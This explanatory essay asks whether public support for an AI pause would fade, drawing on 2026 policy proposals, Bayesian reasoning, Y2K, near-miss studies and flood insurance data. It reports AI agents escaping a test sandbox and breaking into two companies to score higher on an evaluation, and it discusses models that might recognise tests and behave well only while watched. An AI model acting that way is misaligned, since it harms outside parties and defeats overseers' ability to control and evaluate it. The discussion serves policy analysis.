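# Why support for an AI pause might fade: a weakening sense of danger and visible forgone benefits

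## The proposals to slow AI and the claim that support would not last

An AI pause is a deliberate halt or marked slowing in the development of more capable artificial intelligence, through law, treaty or agreement among companies. It is meant to gain time for other precautions. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* gives as examples tighter security around biological laboratories and better alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend.

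One doubt about an AI pause is whether support for it would last. If governments or companies slow AI down and no catastrophe follows, the danger may come to seem exaggerated, while the treatments, income and cheaper services that people gave up remain visible. The public and the people in power may then stop supporting the restriction. As of early December 2026, no general AI pause has ever been in force, so there is no direct evidence of whether this would happen. Most of the evidence has to come from other dangers and other technologies.

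### Forms of pause, and how a pause ends

The bluntest proposal for slowing AI is to halt larger training runs, the long computations in which developers fit models to data. Bigger runs have tended to produce more capable models, so a government or a group of companies could try to slow progress by forbidding runs above a certain size.

A limit on building data centres, the buildings full of specialised chips where companies train and run AI, would slow the growth of computing power. Capabilities would probably grow slowly too, though companies could still train better models on the machines they have. Under agreed capability limits, developers instead choose a level of ability that no model may pass until they have shown adequate safeguards. They can then raise the limit and repeat the process.

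Whoever imposes a pause can usually lift it. Congress can repeal a law, a government can leave a treaty, and a company can drop a voluntary promise on any afternoon. Agreements among companies have a legal weakness as well: antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors, might prevent them, as Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

A pause is reversed if it ends before the conditions for ending it are met. Suppose several companies agree not to pass a limit until outside testers can reliably monitor models above it. If the companies pass the limit once the testers can do this, the pause has ended as planned. If they pass it sooner because a rival is gaining or because nobody worries any more, the pause has been reversed. A pause also counts as reversed if the law stays on the books but exemptions, higher thresholds or lax inspection let development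 return to its old speed.

### What people proposed in 2026

Proposals to slow AI first drew wide attention in 2023, when more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed a letter calling on AI laboratories to pause for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders cited the letter when it announced a bill on 25 March in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York, want an immediate federal moratorium on AI data centres. It would last until national safeguards ensure that AI is safe and effective, that workers share in the economic gains, and that the technology does not raise electricity prices or damage the environment. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing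 equipment to countries without comparable safeguards.

Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors. Her office repeated those conditions in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), but also said more simply that the ban on construction and expansion would last until Congress passes comprehensive legislation on AI's economic, environmental and safety effects. The two endings are not quite equivalent. A Congress tired of the moratorium could effectively reverse it while appearing to end it as planned, by passing a thin law, calling it comprehensive and lifting the ban with the safeguards still missing.

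In July the concern spread to the AI companies themselves. On 21 July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a locked test environment and reached the open internet. They had then broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

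A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need. They were most worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. They did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they do not want a pause.

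Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September. He argued for slowing down because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and because the Hugging Face incident had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do with greater abilities. His plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to their work; companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress; and democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones. He thought the 2023 call had made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He thinks an extra year or two spent studying current models could greatly reduce the risk.

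Amodei calls his proposal "pacing" rather than a pause, and he does not mean halting training by it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build it first, that the benefits are great and that safe development is possible. The same essay nonetheless proposes legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. If such a law slowed development markedly, it would be a pause in the broad sense and would need the same lasting support.

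Anthropic has also acted alone. It delayed pretraining its next model (the first stage, in which the model learns from a mass of text) by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, as Landymore (2026) described in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. This wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

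On 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a laboratory would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure. But Altman and Brockman did not name a first limit, anyone to check compliance or a penalty for a breach, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

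Anthropic responded on 4 December through its chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity alone would make a poor limit. It captures only what a model has learned in pretraining, and not in reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Such a limit would therefore push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, and they could undermine the agreement without breaking it.

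None of this amounts to a general pause. Six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump at the White House in late September, but Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as a voluntary document about internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Federal officials temporarily kept some finished models from users in 2026, but this did not restrict development. More than 100 American communities had data-centre moratoriums by March, but companies can build elsewhere. AI developers that have stopped training have done so individually.

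### The argument in five steps

The claim that support for a pause would not last breaks into five steps:

1. Support for a pause rests on a felt danger.
2. A quiet period weakens that feeling, even if the pause caused the quiet.
3. The benefits that people give up stay visible or grow.
4. The people who decide follow the change in opinion, or give way to those who lose by the pause.
5. So the pause ends early.

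A person supports the pause while the harm they feel it is preventing outweighs the benefits they feel they are forgoing. As time passes quietly, the harm seems smaller and the forgone benefits seem larger, so the person may eventually stop supporting the pause. The claim is that support would end early, meaning that enough people would withdraw it, and those in power would act on that, before the conditions for a planned end are met. The argument therefore has little force against a six-week delay, but much more against a moratorium that must wait for Congress to settle the economics, safety and environmental effects of AI.

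Each step of the argument could be false. Support for a pause may rest on something other than fear of a catastrophe, as with the data-centre bill. Its sponsors speak of existential harm, but they speak as much of electricity bills, lost jobs, surveillance and sexual deepfakes. A year without catastrophe removes none of these concerns, and someone who opposes a data centre because of the price of power is reminded of it every month. If such grievances sustain support for a pause, the argument fails at its first step. The argument fits the company insiders better, since "Pacing the Frontier" followed the Hugging Face disclosure by a week and Amodei names the incident as one of his two reasons. It still fits only partly, because his other reason is a judgement about the speed of AI research, which he could continue to hold through a quiet year.

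The second step is about salience, meaning how readily a danger comes to mind and how much it affects what people think and do. The step is false if salience lasts without new events, or if people credit the pause for the calm. It also doesn't apply if smaller incidents keep renewing the worry, so that the calm never comes. It is unclear whether smaller incidents would have that effect. The Hugging Face breach was a near miss, an event that could have been a disaster but did little harm. Within two months, Amodei conceded that it is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Yet it led one laboratory to halt its training and helped persuade the head of another to call for a slowdown. Perhaps only the people closest to an incident learn from it.

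A pause on development would leave people the AI they already have, and under the milder proposals new models would keep arriving. The forgone benefits would be things like a treatment that an unbuilt model would have found, which no patient could identify. If the benefits stay this abstract, *B* barely changes and the third step is false. But the advocates of slowing down do a good deal to make them concrete. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the text of the November proposal, gives help with finding treatments as a reason to keep building. A patient who believes these forecasts can estimate roughly what they would lose from a two-year delay.

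The fourth step depends on the form of the pause. If Congress passes a moratorium with no fixed end date, opponents need a new majority to repeal it, and it may stay in force if the public merely loses interest. A voluntary limit lasts only as long as every company keeps choosing it. Those in power might also maintain a pause because they know more than the public does, for instance from evaluators working inside the laboratories. But the fourth step includes pressure from those who lose by a pause, which doesn't require any change in public feeling. OpenAI, in a statement Constantin quotes, says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Investors and executives facing such losses could undo a pause while most people were still afraid, so showing that fear of AI lasts would not be enough to show that a pause would.

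The conclusion holds only if all of this happens before *T*, and a serious new incident could push *D* back up at any point. A reader who gives each of the first four steps an 80 per cent chance, if the earlier ones hold, should put the chance of all four at about 41 per cent. That figure excludes other ways a pause could end, such as a change of government or a rival country's refusal to join, which could end it whatever people felt about the danger.

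Support can also fade for the good reason that the danger has shrunk. If Amodei is right about what a year or two of alignment work could do, and researchers do the work, people should be less worried afterward, and continuing to demand the same restrictions would also be a mistake. Polls alone would show the same drop in worry whether people had learned that evaluators can now monitor the strongest models or had simply gone two years without bad news. Telling these cases apart would require examining the models and what researchers did with the time.

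## What a period without catastrophe does and does not prove

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, can show how much a quiet period should reduce someone's fear of AI. The rule compares how likely the evidence would be if the belief were true with how likely it would be if the belief were false. The belief should change a lot if the evidence is much likelier in one case than in the other, and very little if it is about equally likely in both.

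If a pause works, a period without catastrophe is likely whether or not AI is dangerous. Such a period is therefore almost no evidence that AI is safe.

### Ten quiet years in numbers

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that unrestrained AI is dangerous. If it is, they expect a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe each year without a pause, and 0.5 per cent with one. If it isn't, the chance is zero either way. (These numbers are only for illustration. Nobody knows the real ones.)

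Suppose there are 2,000 worlds that fit this description, all with a pause, and that AI is dangerous in 1,000 of them and safe in the rest. A dangerous world has a 0.995 chance of getting through one year without a catastrophe, so its chance of getting through ten is 0.995^10, or about 0.951. About 951 of the dangerous worlds will therefore go ten years without a catastrophe, as will all 1,000 safe ones. Someone who knows only that their own world has done so should put the chance that AI is dangerous at 951 out of 1,951, or about 49 per cent, down from 50 per cent at the start.

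Someone else forgets that the pause was in force. They reason that a dangerous world has a 0.9 chance of avoiding catastrophe each year, and so a 0.349 chance of avoiding it for ten years. They therefore put the chance that the world is dangerous at 349 out of 1,349, or about 26 per cent. The arithmetic is right, but the 0.9 figure applies to a world without a pause. With the pause in force, it would take about 210 years without catastrophe to justify the same drop.

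The general formula uses odds, meaning the chance that AI is dangerous divided by the chance that it is safe:

odds after = odds before × (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Here *n* is the number of years without a catastrophe, and *p* is the yearly chance of one under the conditions that actually held, assuming AI is dangerous. The mistake is to set *p* to the yearly chance in a world without a pause.

This could easily change a decision. Someone at 49 per cent should expect a yearly risk of about 4.9 per cent if the pause ends, and someone at 26 per cent should expect about 2.6 per cent. If both would accept a yearly risk of up to 3 per cent for the benefits of faster progress, only the second will vote to end the pause.

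Years without a catastrophe are stronger evidence that AI is not dangerous if developers don't fully observe the pause, for example because some train large models in secret. If AI is dangerous, these violations create more chances for a catastrophe, so getting through ten years without one would be less likely.

| Yearly chance of catastrophe under the pause, if AI is dangerous | Chance of ten quiet years, if AI is dangerous | Belief that AI is dangerous after ten quiet years |
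|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95% | 49% |
| 2% | 82% | 45% |
| 5% | 60% | 37% |
| 10% (the pause does nothing) | 35% | 26% |

The last row gives the same answer as leaving the pause out of the calculation, so someone who thinks the pause is useless can reasonably be reassured by ten quiet years. Two people can watch the same decade, both reason correctly, and still reach very different conclusions because they disagree about enforcement.

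Most people would be unsure how well a pause works, so suppose someone gives equal chances to the first and last rows of the table. After ten quiet years, their belief that AI is dangerous should fall from 50 to about 39 per cent, and their belief that the pause is effective should rise from 50 to about 59 per cent. It's reasonable for them to worry a little less about AI, but they should also have more confidence in the pause.

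A pause can also be partial. If it stops companies from training larger models but leaves existing ones in use, ten years without catastrophe are good evidence about the safety of the existing models, but much weaker evidence about larger models that nobody has built. People could still use the existing models' good record to argue for building larger ones.

### The preparedness paradox and the Year 2000 problem

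The preparedness paradox is that successful prevention leaves little harm to see, so people conclude that the danger was small. *The Prophet's Paradox*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, says that "the more the prophet is believed beforehand, the less they are credited afterward." One critic had told the blogger that warnings in the 1980s about the ozone layer were exaggerated, although an international treaty had since cut the chemicals that were damaging it.

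The paradox explains how people can undervalue prevention that worked, but it can't show that prevention worked in any particular case, because a false alarm also ends without a catastrophe. People have argued for more than two decades about whether prevention worked in the case of the Year 2000 problem, or Y2K.

Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s experts warned that this could bring down banks, power supplies and air navigation. Organisations around the world checked and rewrote their software, at a cost of as much as 500 billion US dollars according to *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005). On 1 January 2000, the worst failure reported from Australia or New Zealand was a bus ticket machine that stamped the wrong date. The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* asked whether the public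 had fallen for the biggest con of all time. Quiggin later recalled in *Y2K* that "everyone claimed victory", the sceptics because nothing had happened and the supporters of the repairs because they believed the repairs had prevented a disaster.

Both sides can explain the calm in countries that had made the repairs, but some countries had done little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated late that year that only 15 per cent of Italians knew what the bug was. A British task force advised travellers to stay out of Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Italy had no serious trouble. Because Italy was close to a world without a pause, Bayes' rule makes its quiet new year much stronger evidence than Australia's that the danger had been overstated.

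In defence of the repairs, the CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argued that developing countries depended less on technology and were more used to coping when it failed, and that companies which had skipped the work were lucky. Other defenders suggested that the late starters had borrowed solutions from the United States. Quiggin accepts the first argument for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere. If anything, countries with older machines should have had more trouble, since old programs were the source of the problem. Experts had also said that organisations needed to check vast numbers of individual devices, and Italy couldn't have borrowed those checks from another country. If borrowed solutions were enough, Australia could have used them too.

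Quiggin also thinks people could have known this earlier. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35 per cent of Y2K failures would come during 1999, as companies began financial years that ran into 2000, which implied about twice as many failures in 2000. No critical system failed in 1999, even though some of these organisations were poorly prepared, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero. That estimate is a little too confident, because even if three failures were expected in 1999, there was about a one in twenty chance of seeing none. But the expected number for 2000 would then have been only about six, which is far from the collapse of a modern economy.

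Quiggin seems to be right that the breakdown people feared was unlikely even without most of the repairs. But he agrees that the repairs prevented some minor problems, and he would have kept a vigorous effort for the few systems that must never stop. For everything else he recommends "fix on failure", which means waiting for a fault and then repairing it. This works for a payroll program because someone can repair it the next morning, but the worst AI accidents that people fear would leave no chance to make repairs afterwards.

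The 2009 influenza pandemic fits the paradox less well, though it is often cited as another example. The World Health Organization declared a pandemic of a new H1N1 virus in June 2009, and governments ordered huge amounts of vaccine. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated fewer than one in ten of its people. Most infections were mild. In 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body of national legislators, criticised the handling of the pandemic for wasting public money and causing unjustified fear.

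The pandemic still killed between about 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year, by later estimates, but the virus was less deadly than officials had feared. Prevention explains little of the pandemic's mildness, because in many countries the vaccine arrived when the autumn wave was already near its peak. So people were right to lower their estimate of how dangerous this virus was, but they had no good reason to conclude that the next one would be mild too. The mildness also doesn't show that officials made a bad decision, because they had to order vaccine months ahead, when nobody knew how deadly the virus would be.

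### When a near miss reassures people

People should learn more from a near miss than from a quiet year, because something did go wrong. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff to rate the manager of a space project. Some participants read that the mission had succeeded, some that it had failed, and some that it had narrowly escaped failure by luck. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one whose mission failed.

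In a second set of experiments, Dillon and Tinsley gave all participants the same data on how often equipment failed, but gave only some of them a paragraph about an earlier near miss. Those who read it felt safer and chose the riskier option more often, although the calculated risk was the same for everyone.

Near misses can also make experts less cautious. In *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) gave members of the public and specialists in risk and natural disasters choices about floods and hurricanes. In both groups, people who had experienced a near miss bought less flood insurance, or none, and were less willing to evacuate. Dillon told Newswise that people may admit that chance saved them and still come to treat a good outcome as "more of a sure thing".

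But a near miss doesn't always reassure people. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied this with stories about hurricanes, a cruise and an oil rig. People took fewer precautions when the story highlighted that a disaster had been avoided, which they took as a sign of resilience, but this reassurance disappeared when the story highlighted that a disaster had almost happened, which they took as a sign of vulnerability. In a later hurricane experiment, Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, found that people who read about a harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than people who read nothing about the past or people who read about a near miss with visible bad consequences. So a frightening near miss can cancel the false comfort of a harmless one, but it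 is less clear that it makes people more careful than they would have been anyway.

People could see the Hugging Face breach as reassuring, because the AI agents did very little damage, or as worrying, because they escaped from their test environment.

These experiments don't quite show the mistake in the Bayesian example. Dillon's *Close encounters* proposes that a near miss changes how bad people imagine the event would be, but not how likely they think it is. If that also holds for AI, reminding people that the pause was in force might not be enough. They could accept that the odds haven't changed and still find it harder to picture anything terrible.

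It can also be sensible to relax after a near miss. An engineer who knows that one near miss in twenty becomes an accident should worry a lot when near misses become more common. But someone who doesn't know the ratio learns about it from each near miss that ends harmlessly, and after a hundred of them can reasonably conclude that the safety margins are good. With AI, nobody has seen enough serious accidents to know the ratio, so experts and the public could draw opposite lessons from the same incident and both be reasonable.

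Outside the laboratory the effect looks smaller. In *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2023) surveyed 871 people in areas at risk of flooding as the hurricane approached Florida in 2019. The storm missed Florida, and several months later they surveyed 255 of the same people again. Average worry about flooding had fallen from 2.6 to 2.4. Concern about the consequences, the perceived chance of a flood and the expected cost of repairs did not change significantly. Even the small fall in worry may have little to do with the near miss, since people naturally worry more while a hurricane is approaching.

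People may also keep taking precautions after a disaster misses them. Dillon describes an earlier study of South Carolina residents who evacuated before Hurricane Bertha in 1996, which then struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran came later that year, the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in their decisions about whether to leave. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter* reviews research on farm accidents with similarly mixed results. In some of the studies, farmers became more cautious after a close call, while in others they felt more in control and took more risks.

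All of this evidence comes from dangers that people already know are real. Floridians know that hurricanes exist and that another will come in a year or two. Many people doubt that an AI catastrophe is possible, so a harmless incident might reassure them more than Dorian reassured Floridians.

### Disasters that leave no witnesses

Some catastrophes would leave nobody to learn from them. *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* (2025) imagines two civilisations that face asteroids. The first watches for asteroids, deflects those it finds, and concludes that its strategy works. The second does nothing, and reaches the same conclusion if no asteroid comes. If one does come, the second civilisation is destroyed. So every surviving civilisation that neglected the danger will find that neglect has worked so far. The essay relates this to the "anthropic shadow", the idea that observers tend to underestimate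 dangers that would have left no observers.

Suppose that none of the 2,000 imaginary worlds has a pause, and that any catastrophe kills everyone in the world where it happens. After ten years, 349 of the 1,000 dangerous worlds are left, and none of them has had a catastrophe. A historian in any of these worlds who estimated the yearly risk by counting past catastrophes would get zero, although the true figure is 10 per cent.

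Survival can still be evidence of safety. All 1,000 of the safe worlds are left too, so 26 per cent of the surviving worlds are dangerous, down from 50 per cent at the start. If people can treat themselves as living in a randomly chosen surviving world, ten years without a pause or a catastrophe should reassure them quite a lot. Philosophers disagree about whether people can reason this way about their own existence. Those who think they can't would say that people should still put the chance that their world is dangerous at 50 per cent.

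The problem also applies only to disasters that kill everyone. An AI accident that shut down a country's hospitals for a week would leave many witnesses, and most accounts of how AI could go badly wrong include smaller failures along the way. If years pass without such failures in places where AI is heavily used and nothing would have prevented them, their absence should count as ordinary evidence.

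### Evidence that could change a supporter's mind

A sceptic could fairly object that supporters of a pause can claim to be right whatever happens, since they can treat a catastrophe as proof of the danger and its absence as proof that the pause worked. Quiggin saw the same problem in the Y2K programme, where the absence of serious problems "could always be attributed to the success of the remediation program". He thinks this distorted decisions from the start. An official who argued for fewer repairs had little to gain from being right and would have been blamed for any failure, while one who argued for more ran almost no risk. After the new year passed without serious problems, nobody was sued for overspending. The Australian government spent about 600 million Australian dollars and published a 17-page report that did not attempt to compare costs and benefits.

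Supporters of an AI pause can answer that they are ruling out only one kind of evidence, years without catastrophe under a working pause, and that Bayes' rule requires this. This is a good answer only if they accept other kinds of evidence, and preferably say beforehand which results would make them less worried.

Tests on existing models are the obvious source of stronger evidence, because they can continue during a pause. Suppose the tests would find serious hidden misbehaviour 80 per cent of the time if AI is dangerous, and would raise a false alarm 20 per cent of the time if it is safe. Someone who thinks there is a 49 per cent chance that AI is dangerous should drop to about 19 per cent if the tests find nothing, and rise to about 79 per cent if they find something. One good set of tests can therefore change that belief far more than ten years without a catastrophe, and in either direction.

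How much a lack of findings proves depends on how good the tests are, because a dangerous model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. If the tests would catch only 30 per cent of dangerous cases, finding nothing should lower the belief only to about 45 per cent. Researchers can estimate the share the tests catch by deliberately training models to misbehave and then testing them. But the pause is mainly about models that don't exist yet, so researchers would have to compare weaker and stronger existing models, see whether misbehaviour grows with ability, and extrapolate.

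Countries outside the pause could serve as a comparison, as Italy did in 2000. If they build systems as capable as the ones the pause forbids and use them widely for years without serious trouble, supporters of the pause should take that as strong evidence against their fears. But this would be a dangerous way to find out, because an AI catastrophe might spread beyond the country that caused it, whereas Italy's computer failures would mostly have stayed in Italy.

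Tests could also help show whether the danger was always exaggerated or whether research during the pause reduced it. Researchers could train two copies of the same model, one with the safety methods developed during the pause and one with only the older methods. If both behave well under demanding tests, the original fear was probably exaggerated. If only the copy with the new methods behaves well, the danger was real and the pause gave people time to deal with it. Either result would be a reason to relax the restrictions. In the example, research could cut the yearly risk from dangerous AI without a pause from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. Someone who still thinks there is a 49 per cent chance that AI built the old way is dangerous should then expect a risk of about 1 per cent a year from ending the pause, down from almost 5 per cent.

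## How quickly a danger fades from mind

Few people use Bayes' rule to work out how much worry a quiet period justifies. Their worry depends a good deal on what they can remember or picture. If it fades faster than the evidence warrants, a pause could lose support even though nobody has learned anything reassuring about AI.

The best measurements of this fading come from American flood insurance, which most homeowners can buy or drop every year. In three large studies, the number of policies rose by 7 to 9 per cent after a flood and returned to its old level within three to nine years. But part of that decline had causes other than forgetting, and in one part of New York the increase had not faded nine years after a storm.

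### How people judge a rare danger

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the name "availability heuristic" to the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, they asked people whether letters such as K appear more often as the first or the third letter of English words. Most people wrongly chose the first, because words that begin with K are easier to think of.

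The habit usually works, because common things are easier to recall than rare ones. It misleads people when an example is vivid for some other reason, as after a recent flood or a week of television coverage. When people have no examples to recall, they may judge a danger by how easily they can imagine it. Tversky and Kahneman used the example of an expedition, which seems very dangerous if someone describes many possible mishaps, but safe if the real hazards are hard to think of. People have to judge the danger of an AI catastrophe this way, because nobody remembers one.

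Paul Slovic, another psychologist, studied why people fear some hazards far more than you would expect from the number of deaths they cause. He and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on qualities such as how controllable and how well understood they were. Two broad dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity, explained most of the differences in the ratings. Dread was high for hazards that seemed uncontrollable and could kill many people at once. Unfamiliarity was high for hazards that were new, hard to observe or slow to show their effects. Dread mattered more than unfamiliarity. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it.

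An AI catastrophe probably scores high on both dread and unfamiliarity. During a pause, the unfamiliarity should wear off as people spend years using much the same models. The dread should fade less, because getting used to a chatbot doesn't make losing control of a far stronger system less terrible to imagine.

How people learn about a risk also affects how much weight they give it. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students choices between pairs of gambles. Half of the students read the odds. The other half could press two unlabelled buttons as often as they liked to see what each paid, before choosing one to play for money. In one problem, the options were a certain loss of 3 points and a 10 per cent chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of the students who had read the odds,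 64 per cent took the certain loss, compared with only 28 per cent of those who had pressed the buttons.

The students who learned by pressing buttons typically stopped after about 15 presses, and 78 per cent of them saw the rare outcome less often than its true odds implied. Fox and Hadar suggested in 2006 that this sampling error explains the result, but Barron and Ursino argued in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (2013) that it explains only part of it. The dispute matters little for a pause, because people's real experience of disasters is also a small sample. Someone who faces a 1 per cent chance of a flood each year has about a 60 per cent chance of going 50 years without one.

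At the start of a pause, people know about AI catastrophe only from descriptions, such as forecasts and expert warnings. As the pause goes on, they also experience time passing without a catastrophe. If they gradually come to rely on that experience instead of the descriptions, their fear should fall.

*Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) tested whether stating a risk over a longer period still leads people to choose protection when they decide repeatedly and see each result. A 1 per cent yearly chance of a flood sounds negligible, for example, but over a 30-year mortgage it amounts to a 26 per cent chance of at least one flood. In six experiments with real money at stake, the effect of stating the longer-term risk did not shrink. This is some reason to doubt that quiet years must erase a clear warning, although the experiments were far shorter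 than a pause would be, and the participants had no reason to distrust the number.

### The issue-attention cycle

People can remember a danger perfectly well and still lose interest in it. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that American public attention to a domestic problem usually passes through five stages:

1. The problem exists, and some experts are alarmed, but the public has hardly noticed. Conditions are often worse at this point than they will be later.
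2. A dramatic series of events alarms the public. People are also enthusiastic, because they believe that society can solve the problem quickly.
3. People gradually realise that a real solution would cost a great deal of money and require sacrifices from large groups. Part of the problem turns out to come from arrangements that benefit millions of them.
4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, some find the subject threatening and avoid thinking about it, and others are bored. By this time another issue is usually entering the second stage.
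5. The problem gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, but the agencies and programmes created in the second stage mostly survive.

Downs's example of the third stage was smog. Americans disliked it, but it came from cars, which they liked and kept buying.

This complicates the argument that support for a pause would fade, which treats the weakening fear and the visible forgone benefits as separate steps. For Downs, people stop thinking about a problem because of what they would have to give up to solve it. If people felt they were giving up a lot for a pause, they could stop thinking about the danger even if alarming incidents continued. They might also keep thinking about it for longer than the lack of incidents alone would suggest if the pause required little sacrifice.

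Downs thought only some problems go through the cycle. Those problems tend to hurt a minority much more than everyone else, to come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and to be no longer exciting. AI clearly has the second trait. The first is harder to judge, because a catastrophe could hurt everyone but during a pause it would not yet have hurt anyone. The third doesn't fit AI in 2026 at all, because new models arrive constantly, but a pause could make AI dull.

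Downs based the cycle on his own observation and did not measure it. Peters and Hogwood tested it in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) by counting 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, which came during or just after the peak of public concern. Activity then fell, but in the areas where they could compare both sides of the peak, it was on average 66 per cent higher afterwards than before. The count is a rough measure of effort because it includes mergers and closures, though the creation of new agencies also tended to be higher after the peak than before it.

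If a surge of public worry creates an agency with staff and a budget, the agency will probably outlast the worry, because its employees and clients have a reason to defend it. It is less clear that a restriction such as a pause would last, since it mainly gives companies something to attack.

### What flood insurance shows about forgetting

Ordinary American home insurance doesn't cover floods. Homeowners who want cover buy a separate policy through a federal programme and renew it every year, and a flood hardly changes the price. A rise in purchases after a flood is therefore a fairly good sign that people have become more worried, and better evidence than a survey answer because buying a policy costs them money.

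Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, compared records of flood insurance policies in 10,841 communities with every flood from 1990 to 2007 for which the president declared a disaster. He measured each community against its own level in the year before a flood, allowing for other changes in its state. Policies per person were 8 per cent higher in the year of the flood and 9 per cent higher a year later. The increase then shrank steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish it from zero. Less precise data going back to 1980 show a similar jump that fades over about 15 years, according to the American Economic Association's *Will there be a spike in flood insurance take-up in 2016* (2016).

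Purchases also rose in communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one. The increase was about 3 per cent, a third of that in the flooded places, and the effect lasted six years. Within a market, distance from the flood made no difference. People also didn't react more strongly when the flooded county had a flood history like their own, which should have made the news more relevant to them. They seem to have responded to the coverage itself and given little thought to what the flood implied about their own homes.

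Gallagher then asked what kind of learning would produce this pattern. A homeowner with a perfect memory would use every past year:

expected yearly chance of a flood = (*S* + *α*) / (*t* + *α* + *β*)

Here *t* is the number of years observed and *S* is the number of those years with a flood. The homeowner's initial estimate is *α* / (*α* + *β*), and they hold it more firmly when *α* + *β* is larger.

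To allow for forgetting, he weighted each year by *δ*ᵏ, where *k* is how many years ago it was and *δ* is less than 1. *S* is then the sum of the weights of the flood years, and *t* is the sum of the weights of all years.

Suppose a town floods once every ten years on average, and two homeowners both start with *α* = 1 and *β* = 9. One remembers everything, including five floods in the past 50 years. The other forgets with *δ* = 0.8, so each year counts for a fifth less than it did the year before. Both estimate the yearly risk at 10 per cent. Then the town floods, and a run of dry years follows. (The numbers are invented, but the formula is Gallagher's.)

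| | Estimate with perfect memory | Estimate with forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Before the flood | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Just after the flood | 11.5% | 16.0% |
| After 1 dry year | 11.3% | 14.1% |
| After 3 dry years | 10.9% | 11.4% |
| After 5 dry years | 10.6% | 9.7% |
| After 9 dry years | 10.0% | 7.9% |

The forgetful homeowner's estimate jumps four times as far and returns to its starting point in less than five years. It then keeps falling until it is well below the true risk. The real data looked more like the right-hand column. No version with perfect memory could match both the size of the jump and the speed of the decline.

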